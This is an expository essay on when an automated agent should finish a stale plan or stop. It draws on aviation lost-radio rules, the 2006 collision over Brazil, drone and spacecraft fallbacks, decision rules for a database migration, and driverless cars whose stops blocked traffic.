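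The rules don't always tell pilots who lose radio contact to follow the last approved plan. If the weather is clear, or becomes clear later, the US rule requires them to continue by sight and land as soon as practicable (section 91.185 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, eCFR, *IFR operations*). The international rule, in the International Civil Aviation Organization's *Annex 2* (2024), also has pilots land at the nearest suitable airfield if they can see, but lets them complete the instrument flight if they think that is wiser. In cloud, where pilots can't see other aircraft or the ground, both rules have them fall back on earlier plans.

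### The US rule: route, height and time

For the route, the eCFR text sets an order of precedence:

1. The pilots follow the route in their last clearance.
2. If a controller was steering them by giving headings, they fly straight to the point, route or airway that the controller said the headings would lead to.
3. If they have no assigned route, they take the one that controllers told them to expect.
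4. If they have neither, they take the route in the flight plan they filed before departure.

For altitude, pilots fly each segment of the route at the highest of three values rather than going down a list. The three are the last altitude assigned, the minimum for instrument flight on that segment, and the altitude controllers told them to expect. An expected altitude counts only from the time or place the controller gave for it, according to a note in the Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, the AIM (2023).

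Suppose a controller has assigned 7,000 feet and told the pilots to expect 10,000 feet at point B. The minimum altitude is 8,000 feet before B, 11,000 feet on the next segment and 9,000 feet after that. If the radio fails before B, the pilots fly at 8,000 feet as far as B, then at 11,000 feet, then at 10,000 feet. If it fails after B and the controller never ordered the climb, the expected altitude no longer applies, so the pilots fly at 11,000 feet and then at 9,000 feet.

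The rule also covers the clearance limit, the point where the clearance ends. If the approach to the airport begins there, the pilots start down as close as possible to the time controllers told them to expect further clearance, or to their estimated time of arrival if they were given no such time. If the approach begins somewhere else, they leave the limit at the time they were given, or on reaching it if they were given none. They then fly to a point where an approach begins and start down as close as possible to their estimated time of arrival.

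### The international rule puts a time limit on the last instruction

Under the ICAO rule, the pilots first keep their last assigned speed and level, or climb to the minimum altitude if that is higher. Where controllers use radar, the pilots do this for seven minutes from the latest of three events: the aircraft reaches the assigned level, the pilots set their transponder to code 7600, or they fail to report at a compulsory reporting point. A transponder answers radar with the aircraft's identity and height, and code 7600 signals a radio failure. Where controllers don't use radar, the period is 20 minutes from a missed compulsory report, unless a regional agreement sets a different rule. After either period, the pilots change to the speeds and levels in the filed flight plan.

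So the older plan eventually replaces the newer one, which makes sense if the last instruction was temporary. A controller may hold an aircraft at a low level for a few minutes while another passes overhead, but nobody intends it to fly the whole route at that height. The filed plan covers the whole flight, and the pilot and the controller both have a copy.

The US rule has no such time limit for height. An aircraft last assigned 37,000 feet stays there unless a higher altitude applies, even if its filed plan calls for a descent halfway through the flight. The two rules can therefore put an aircraft at different heights after the same radio failure, even with the same filed plan.

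### Why controllers want the aircraft to be predictable

According to the FAA's *Two‐way Radio Communications Failure*, controllers assume that a pilot they can't reach is following section 91.185. A note to the ICAO rule describes a similar assumption about its own procedure. Controllers can then clear other aircraft out of the way, much as MADER's drones plan around trajectories that the others have committed to. A pilot who took a shorter route would save fuel, but might fly into airspace that a controller had just given to another aircraft.

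A rule that every silent aircraft must descend to 10,000 feet and circle would be as predictable as the old plan, provided everyone knew it. The old plan's advantage is that controllers have already checked at least part of it against other traffic, and that it takes the aircraft somewhere it can land. Following the plan may also require the pilots to circle near the destination until the time for their descent.

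Code 7600 helps because controllers can see from it that the pilots know about the failure. Where setting the code starts the seven minutes, controllers can also work out when the aircraft will change level. But the FAA warns pilots that they may be outside radar coverage, in which case nobody will see the code. The FAA also acknowledges that no regulation can cover every situation, and it allows pilots to depart from the rule as far as an emergency requires. The pilot decides whether a radio failure is an emergency.

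All this depends on the pilots and controllers having the same plan in mind, and on someone noticing when they lose contact. Neither condition was met over Brazil in 2006.

### Two aircraft at 37,000 feet

On 29 September 2006, an Embraer Legacy business jet left São José dos Campos, near São Paulo, for Manaus in the Amazon. Under its filed plan, it would fly at flight level 370 (about 37,000 feet) as far as Brasília. There it would turn north-west and descend to level 360, then climb to level 380 at a later point called TERES.

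The ground controller read out a shorter version, clearing the Legacy to Manaus at level 370 without mentioning that the level applied only as far as Brasília. The two pilots took it to mean 370 all the way. They had received their copy of the flight plan less than half an hour before departure, and later told investigators that they hadn't been able to interpret the part that listed the level changes.

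Half an hour after the Legacy took off, the crew of a Gol Boeing 737 in Manaus asked for level 370 for their flight to Brasília, on the same airway as the Legacy but in the opposite direction. A controller approved it. The 737's clearance was compatible with the Legacy's filed plan, but not with the clearance the Legacy's pilots had heard.

The Legacy last had two-way radio contact at 18:51, Coordinated Universal Time. The pilots reported that they were at 370, and the controller told them that they were under radar surveillance. Four minutes later, they passed Brasília and turned north-west, still at 370. Nobody told them to descend. An hour later, as the two aircraft approached each other, the people involved had different ideas about the Legacy's level:

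| Person or document | Legacy's level north-west of Brasília |
|---|---|
| Filed flight plan | 360, then 380 from TERES |
| Last clearance the pilots heard | 370 |
| Legacy's pilots | 370 to Manaus |
| Controllers in Brasília | 360 |
| Controllers in the Amazon centre, who were handling the 737 | 360, as Brasília had told them |

At 19:56, the aircraft met head-on at flight level 370 and their left wings collided. The 737 lost about a third of its left wing and broke up as it fell, killing all 154 people on board. The Legacy's pilots landed their damaged jet at a military airfield, and none of the seven people on it was hurt.

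### How 370 became 360 on the controllers' screens

The controllers' mistake began with their software. About two minutes before an aircraft reached a planned change of level, the software replaced the level for which it was cleared with the level requested in its flight plan. The display showed either level in the same place and format. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the Brazilian investigation, calls this a latent design error. The NTSB argues in its *U.S. Detailed Comments on Draft Final Report of Aircraft Accident* that the controller probably believed a colleague had already ordered the descent, because the change was due in that colleague's sector.

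For seven minutes, the screen still showed the Legacy's true level, 370, next to the 360, but the controller didn't act on the difference. At 19:02, the Legacy's transponder stopped transmitting. Tests later found no fault in it, and the investigators thought the captain had most likely switched it to standby by accident while using a nearby control panel. The NTSB says that nobody can determine exactly how it happened, and that in some seat positions a pilot's foot could have touched the controls.

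Without the transponder, the Legacy's collision-avoidance system stopped working, and the 737's couldn't detect the Legacy. The controllers' screens switched to a rough height estimate from another type of radar, which controllers weren't supposed to use to keep aircraft apart. At first, the estimate happened to be consistent with a descent to 360. When the controller went off duty, he told his replacement that the Legacy was at 360.

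The controllers should have left more room between the aircraft when the Legacy's transponder signal was missing. At these heights, aircraft may pass 1,000 feet apart vertically only if they have working transponders and radio contact. Otherwise they need 2,000 feet. The NTSB points out that the Brasília controllers could have asked the Amazon centre to move the 737, which was still in radio contact. Instead, they handed over the Legacy without mentioning that they had lost contact with it.

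### Nobody knew when the silence began to matter

The controllers first tried to call the Legacy at 19:26, 35 minutes after the last contact. By then it was out of range of the frequency they had given it. The pilots first called at 19:48, 57 minutes after the last contact. The two sides made 26 unsuccessful calls between them before the collision. Only one of the five frequencies listed on the pilots' chart for that sector was usable. The pilots heard part of a message on it three minutes before the collision, but another aircraft's transmission blocked their request to repeat it.

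The pilots had little sign that anything was wrong until they started calling. Controllers often have no reason to speak to a crew under radar surveillance, and the Legacy's pilots could still hear other aircraft talking. Silence could therefore mean either that the plan still stood or that nobody could reach them to change it. The NTSB notes that neither the US nor the international rule specifies when contact counts as lost, and that no standard set how often a crew under radar control should check contact. It thinks crews should check often enough to have no doubt.

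The pilots' first unanswered call was at 19:48:16. If they had decided then that the radio had failed and set code 7600, they would have stayed at 370 until 19:55:16 under the present ICAO rule for flight in cloud, then started climbing to 380, the filed level for that stretch. That would have left 98 seconds to gain 1,000 feet, which takes a climb of just over 600 feet per minute. Under the US rule, they would have stayed at 370, since nobody had told them to expect a higher level.

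This comparison favours the international rule only for this accident. With different flight plans, leaving the last assigned level could just as easily put an aircraft in another's path. The sky was also clear, so under either rule the pilots would first have been expected to land. Setting the code would probably have revealed that the transponder was on standby, which might have prevented the collision whichever rule the pilots then followed.

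### Were the pilots wrong to keep to their clearance?

The NTSB's *U.S. Summary Comments on the Draft Final Report of the Aircraft Accident* gives the probable cause as clearances that sent both aircraft along the same airway, in opposite directions, at the same altitude. It lists the loss of the collision-avoidance system and poor communication as contributing factors. The Brazilian investigators also blamed the Legacy crew's planning. The pilots spent much of the flight on a laptop, working out whether they could use a shortened runway at Manaus, and the investigators thought better preparation would have left them more attentive.

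The NTSB disputes that the planning contributed. As long as the pilots believed they were in contact with controllers, they weren't allowed to change level on their own, whatever the filed plan said. By convention, aircraft flying north-west used even levels such as 360 and 380, but controllers could assign others, and pilots had to keep to the level they were assigned. The NTSB accepts that the crew had about an hour to notice the unusual level and ask about it.

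The NTSB has the better argument on this point. A pilot who silently changes to the filed level because the present one looks odd could cause the same kind of collision. Asking for confirmation carries no such risk. The unusual level gave the pilots a good reason to ask, and the radio was probably still in range as they passed Brasília.

### A drone's stored route needs updating

Unlike the Legacy's crew, a drone that depends on a remote pilot can treat a few seconds of silence as a failure, because its control link normally carries a steady stream of signals even when the pilot has no new instruction to send. The drone then follows a procedure stored on board. A small drone may wait briefly in case the link returns, then climb to a preset height and fly back to its take-off point. A larger one may follow a stored route to an area where it can circle safely while the pilot tries to reconnect,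 and eventually land.

The stored route is an approved plan for a situation that may never arise, so it can go stale without anyone noticing. Suppose a survey team launches a drone from a boat, and the drone stores the launch point as its home. The boat then travels at 10 km/h for half an hour. If the link fails, the drone flies accurately to open water 5 km from the boat. Nobody can detect the problem from the drone's normal flight, because the drone doesn't use the stored route until the link fails.

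A drone's stored return route can also become unsafe as the drone moves. A return height of 100 m is enough while the drone stays over a flat valley, but not once it has crossed a 150 m ridge. A return that needs 10 minutes of battery at the start of the survey may need 20 at the far end, or more against the wind. The pilot therefore has to check the stored route before each new stage of the flight.

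The pilot can update the route only while the link works. If the drone is likely to lose the link behind the ridge, it should receive its new return height, and confirm that the change is stored, before crossing. Otherwise, the link might fail during the update, and the pilot would expect one route while the drone followed another, a mismatch like the one between the two sides over Brazil. Gatekeeper similarly checks the backup trajectory before committing the robot to a new path. Where a drone shares airspace with other aircraft, controllers also need the updated route, or they will clear traffic away from the wrong place.

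### Spacecraft usually pause, but not while entering orbit

When a spacecraft detects a serious fault, it usually abandons its planned activities and enters safe mode. It switches off equipment it doesn't need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun if it has them, keeps a radio link available and waits for engineers on Earth. Waiting is usually safe because a spacecraft coasting between planets needs no engine to stay on course. After a day of missed observations, it will have lost some data but will be almost exactly where the engineers expected. Carrying on with its planned commands after an unexplained fault could drain its battery or point a delicate instrument at the Sun.

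A pause is riskier when the spacecraft has to slow down to enter orbit. When NASA's Cassini reached Saturn in 2004, it had to fire its main engine for about 96 minutes so that the planet's gravity could capture it. If the engine had stopped early and stayed off, Cassini could have flown past Saturn with no practical way to return.

Engineers couldn't have rescued the spacecraft by radio, because signals took about 84 minutes to travel each way. If the engine had failed 10 minutes into the burn, they would have found out 94 minutes after the burn began. A restart command would have arrived at 178 minutes, 82 minutes after the burn should have ended.

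Cassini therefore carried a second main engine, and its software could respond to a fault by switching to that engine and continuing the burn without waiting for Earth. Once Cassini was in orbit, it could safely pause again.

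## When is the old plan more dangerous than stopping?

Cassini's engineers could work out in advance that cutting the burn short would be worse than finishing it. An agent whose models have just changed has to make that comparison immediately. For each plausible model, it needs to estimate the expected loss (the average harm, weighted by probability) of finishing the old plan and of stopping now.

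The loss from stopping is easy to underestimate. Coming to a halt may itself do harm, and the agent may be in danger or in someone's way while it stands still. Someone may also have to repair or repeat work the agent left half done. As with Cullity's shopper, effort already spent counts only if it changes what would be lost by finishing or stopping now.

If one option has the lower loss under every model, the agent should take it. Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree on this much, and that the choice is hard when each option is better in some cases and worse in others.

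### A database migration on a doubtful disk

Suppose a software agent is moving a company's database to a new layout in six steps. It approved the plan when it put the risk of failure at 0.1% a step, and its test for approval allows a total risk of at most 1%. Then a disk starts reporting errors. Under one model the errors are minor and the risk is now 1% a step. Under another the disk is failing and the risk is 5%. A failure costs 100 and ends the migration, and the agent can only stop now or finish. With k steps left and a risk of p at each, the expected loss from finishing is

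$$100\,\bigl(1-(1-p)^k\bigr)$$

The answer depends on when the errors start:

| Steps left | Finishing, at 1% a step | Finishing, at 5% a step | Stopping now | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 22.6 | 4 | Stopping, under both models |
| 4 | 3.9 | 18.5 | 12 | Finishing at 1%, stopping at 5% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 20 | Finishing, under both models |

Stopping does more harm later on because more of the data is in the new layout, while the company's programs still expect the old one. With two steps left, the agent should finish even though the plan is stale. The remaining risk is about 2% under one model and 9.8% under the other. The plan would fail its own approval test under both, but that test doesn't include the harm from stopping.

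According to the documentation for Django, a framework for building websites, a migration that fails partway on a MySQL database can't return to an earlier point, so someone has to undo the changes by hand. AI agents that hand work to one another can also leave a job half-finished. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling errors in such systems, describes a group of agents that produced a design but halted too early, so the agents that should have built and checked it never started.

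### When the models disagree

With four steps left, the comparison doesn't determine whether to follow the old plan or stop. Bewley's rule would keep whichever option the designer had named as the status quo. Two other rules need neither a status quo nor probabilities for the models, but they give opposite answers.

The first is to choose the option with the smallest worst loss. The second is to choose the option with the smallest worst regret. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) defines regret as the extra loss from an option compared with the best choice in the same circumstances:

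$$\text{regret}(a,m) = L(a,m) - \min_b L(b,m)$$

Here L(a, m) is the loss from option a if model m is right. If the risk is 1% a step, an agent that stops loses 12 when it could have lost 3.9, so its regret is 8.1. If the risk is 5%, an agent that finishes loses 18.5 when it could have lost 12, so its regret is 6.5.

| Option | Loss at 1% | Loss at 5% | Worst loss | Regret at 1% | Regret at 5% | Worst regret |
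|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 3.9 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Stop | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |

An agent that minimises its worst loss therefore stops, and one that minimises its worst regret continues.

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) credits the regret rule to Savage in 1951 and describes the worst-case rule, which Wald studied, as intentionally ultra-conservative. The choice between them is still controversial. The worst-case rule minimises the worst loss, which makes sense if the company could survive a loss of 12 but not one of 18.5. However, it ignores what the agent gives up by stopping when the disk is fine. The regret rule counts both needless stops and needless failures as mistakes, which makes sense if the company can absorb either and will face many such choices.

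Both rules implicitly assign a probability to the 5% model. If the agent gives that model a probability q, the expected loss from finishing is 3.9 + 14.6q, which is below the loss of 12 from stopping as long as q is less than about 55%. Minimising the worst loss amounts to setting q at 100%. Minimising the worst regret amounts to setting it at 50%, because with these two options it favours finishing whenever the loss from stopping is more than 11.2, the average of the two losses from finishing. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives the same pattern for a government choosing between a policy whose value it knows and one whose value it doesn't. In that setting, the worst-case rule keeps the known policy whatever the evidence.

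An agent with trustworthy probabilities should use them. If the evidence puts the chance of a failing disk at 10%, finishing has an expected loss of 5.4, so stopping, with a loss of 12, would be hard to defend. An agent without trustworthy probabilities should at least notice that a small error can change the answer. If it has overestimated the loss from stopping, and the true figure is 11 rather than 12, the regret rule also favours stopping.

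Another weakness of the regret rule is that an option the agent rejects can still change its choice. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, measure regret against the best available option, so it depends on which other options are available. Suppose the agent could also switch to a patched version of the migration program that works around a failing disk. Switching means a loss of 8 if the disk is failing and 15 if it isn't, since the patch may introduce faults of its own. The worst regret from finishing rises to 10.5, because the agent could have lost only 8 by switching if the disk is failing. The worst regret is 11.1 from switching and still 8.1 from stopping. The agent therefore stops, even though it has rejected the patch and nothing about finishing or stopping has changed.

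### Will a disk test help?

Suppose the agent can test the disk before it decides, and the test is right nine times out of ten whichever model is correct. A plan to finish if the disk passes and stop if it fails has a worst regret of only 0.8, so an agent that minimises regret should choose that plan.

But if the agent forgets that plan and applies the regret rule from scratch after the test, it will ignore the result. The test is sometimes wrong, so both models are still possible and the regrets are still 6.5 and 8.1. The agent finishes even if the disk has just failed. Lim and Park explain that, in general, an agent that considers all possible probabilities for its models learns nothing from an observation that is possible under every model.

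Under the worst-loss rule, the agent always stops and doesn't use the test. Always stopping has a worst loss of 12, while following the test has a worst loss of 12.7, because one time in ten the agent will finish on a failing disk.

The remedy is to reweight the models as evidence comes in. An agent that initially puts the chance of a failing disk at 50% raises it to 90% after a bad test result and stops, or lowers it to 10% after a good one and finishes. Completed steps are much weaker evidence than the test. If both models have applied from the start, two successful steps lower the chance only from 50% to 48%.

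### Replaying the last prediction blindly

In *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Benders, Ferranti and Köhler (2025) explain how to build a controller for a robot moving among obstacles. Their proof, like others in control theory, relies on the shifted version of the old plan, but they advise against running that plan when the controller can't find a new one. The robot would no longer respond to changes in its own state or its surroundings, which they say can be dangerous. They think it would be better to stop the robot, read the log to find out why the planner failed, and fix the problem.

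This is good advice for a wheeled robot with an engineer nearby, but the argument applies only to carrying on blindly. A robot following an old plan can still correct its drift, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter does, and check the rest of the plan against what its sensors now show.

The planner may find no new plan because its search failed or because an obstacle moved, and only a moved obstacle might be a reason to distrust the old plan. Testing the old plan directly often shows which happened, and it takes much less computation than searching for a new one.

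*Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) includes such a check. If the planner runs out of time, the vehicle can use the latest trajectory from the unfinished search that passes a safety check, or a part of its last plan that is still valid and safe. It can also follow a trajectory that stops it inside the area where it may drive.

The agent needs to compare losses only if the old plan fails the check under some current model or there is no time to check it.

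### A stopped car can block an ambulance

Driverless cars offer plenty of evidence for the warning by Shraga and colleagues that holding still isn't inherently safe. Regulators require an automated car that can no longer drive itself to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually ends with the car stationary in a "minimal risk condition". Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress in *Automated vehicles* that this condition is only the least risky one in the circumstances and not necessarily safe.

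*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents from news reports, public hearings and city records. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach and couldn't clear the road. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, another driverless car in Austin stopped in the road near a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. It obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until responders steered the car out of the way.

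These cases show that stopping can do serious harm, but not how often it does, and the collection doesn't count the crashes that stopping prevented. A comparison between stopping and following the old plan is likely to understate the harm of stopping, because most of the harm in these cases fell on people outside the car, and a model that predicts only the car's own collisions will put that loss close to zero. North Beach also shows that ten cars stopping under the same fallback can close a neighbourhood, where one would only be a nuisance.

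The manoeuvre itself can also go wrong. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a fail-safe manoeuvre might cause a collision when other road users break the rules, for example if a driver is following too closely when the car brakes. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings hasn't performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, because it hasn't checked where the risk is lowest.

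It also matters how long the car will stay stopped. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to stop, and say a remote operator must then decide whether to leave it there, return it to traffic or have it drive, still impaired, to another place. European rules let a fully automated car leave its stopped position once a person or a system confirms that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no rules on what to do if the car is still faulty.

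Suppose a car with a faulty sensor is on a motorway and help would take 20 minutes to arrive. If the chance of another vehicle hitting the stopped car is 0.5% a minute in a traffic lane and 0.05% a minute on the hard shoulder, the total risk is about 9.5% in the lane and 1% on the shoulder. If driving to the next exit carries a 3% risk of an equally bad crash, the car should stop if there is a shoulder and drive on if there isn't. If help could arrive in five minutes, stopping in the lane would carry a risk of about 2.5%, so it would be safer than driving on.

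### How many collisions is a finished journey worth?

Experiments with *AutoAgent0* measure what an automated car gains and loses by stopping. The system checks the trajectories that an existing driving model proposes. Its developers added one component at a time and tested each version on simulated routes with unusual hazards:

| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per 100 routes |
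|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 44.5 |
| Rejects unsafe trajectories and falls back cautiously | 60.0% | 9.5 |
| Also corrects errors in its picture of the scene | 74.0% | 5.0 |
| Also plans recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 14.5 |

For every 100 routes, rejecting unsafe trajectories prevented 35 collisions but reduced the number of successful routes by 3.4. That ratio of about ten collisions avoided per success lost strongly favours the cautious fallback over continuing with a plan that has failed its check.

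The last component lets the car reverse or drive around an obstacle instead of waiting behind it. It added 9.4 successful routes per 100, but also 9.5 collisions. That makes it worth having only if a collision is no worse than an unfinished route, and few passengers would agree that it is. However, the simulation doesn't count the harm that a stationary car does to everyone behind it, so its results make stopping look somewhat better than it is.

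Better perception improved both the safety and progress figures. Some of the apparent conflict between the two came from the car stopping for obstacles that didn't exist and failing to stop for real ones.

### Is it too late to stop?

An agent may no longer be able to stop, or may be able to do so only with much greater harm. Pilots plan for this by calculating a speed called V1 before takeoff. Below V1, they can still abandon the takeoff and stop on the runway. According to SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, once they have passed a correctly calculated V1 they must continue, and the aircraft should be able to climb away safely even if one engine has failed.

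Occasionally, after passing V1, pilots reach liftoff speed and find that the aircraft can't get airborne. They then have to reject the takeoff, although the aircraft will probably run off the end of the runway. V1 saves pilots from having to compare losses at high speed, but its calculation assumes that the aircraft can fly, so the instruction to continue no longer applies when it can't.

A designer can do something similar for the migration. The table shows that the agent should stop if the disk errors start with five steps left and finish if they start with two. Once the designer has estimated how much harm each choice would do, the agent can look up the answer instead of working it out while the disk is failing. It would still need the other figures if a different kind of fault appeared.

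### Thinking while the plan runs

When stopping later means a larger loss, hesitating can be worse than either finishing the plan or stopping at once. Suppose that stopping the migration means a loss of 12 with four steps left and 16 with three. The agent can't decide, lets one more step run and then stops. Its expected loss is 16.8 if the risk is 1% a step and 20.2 if it is 5%. Finishing would have meant an expected loss of 3.9 or 18.5 respectively, and stopping at once a loss of 12, so hesitating was worse than both at either risk level.

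The agent therefore needs a deadline for its decision, set at the point when stopping becomes more harmful, and a default that takes effect if it hasn't decided by then. For the car whose brakes were weaker than expected, that deadline was a quarter of a second away. If the migration can pause between steps without harm, the agent has much longer. The designer has to check that pausing is harmless, since a pause that locks the company's customers out of their accounts already does harm.

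In other plans, stopping does less harm if the agent waits. A delivery robot halfway across a road is in more danger there than it would be on the far pavement, which may be only three seconds away. The agent should therefore estimate the loss from stopping at once and the loss from stopping soon separately.

### Cutting the plan short

An agent often has better choices than finishing the whole plan or stopping on the spot. In the migration, stopping with two steps left costs 20 because the database is in a muddle at that point. Suppose the designer rearranges the steps so that the database is in a consistent state there, and stopping costs only 2. With four steps left, the agent can now run two more steps and stop:

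| Option, with four steps left | Loss at 1% a step | Loss at 5% a step |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | 3.94 | 18.5 |
| Stop now | 12 | 12 |
| Run two more steps, then stop | 3.95 | 11.6 |

Stopping after two more steps is better than stopping now under both models. Compared with finishing, it is almost as good if the disk is fine and much better if the disk is failing. Both the worst-loss rule and the regret rule select it, so the agent no longer has to decide which rule to trust.

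But the safe point has to be close enough. If the agent needed three more steps to reach it, the loss at 5% a step would be about 16, which is worse than stopping now, and the models would be split again. The designer can help by putting such points close together. Django's *How to create database migrations* shows how to do this for a large table whose rows all need a new identifier. The program updates 1,000 rows at a time, and the database makes each batch of changes either completely or not at all. Each batch includes only rows that still lack an identifier, so if the program stops between batches, it can resume later without repeating any work. Until it resumes, some rows have an identifier and others don't, so stopping there does little harm only if the company's other programs can handle both.
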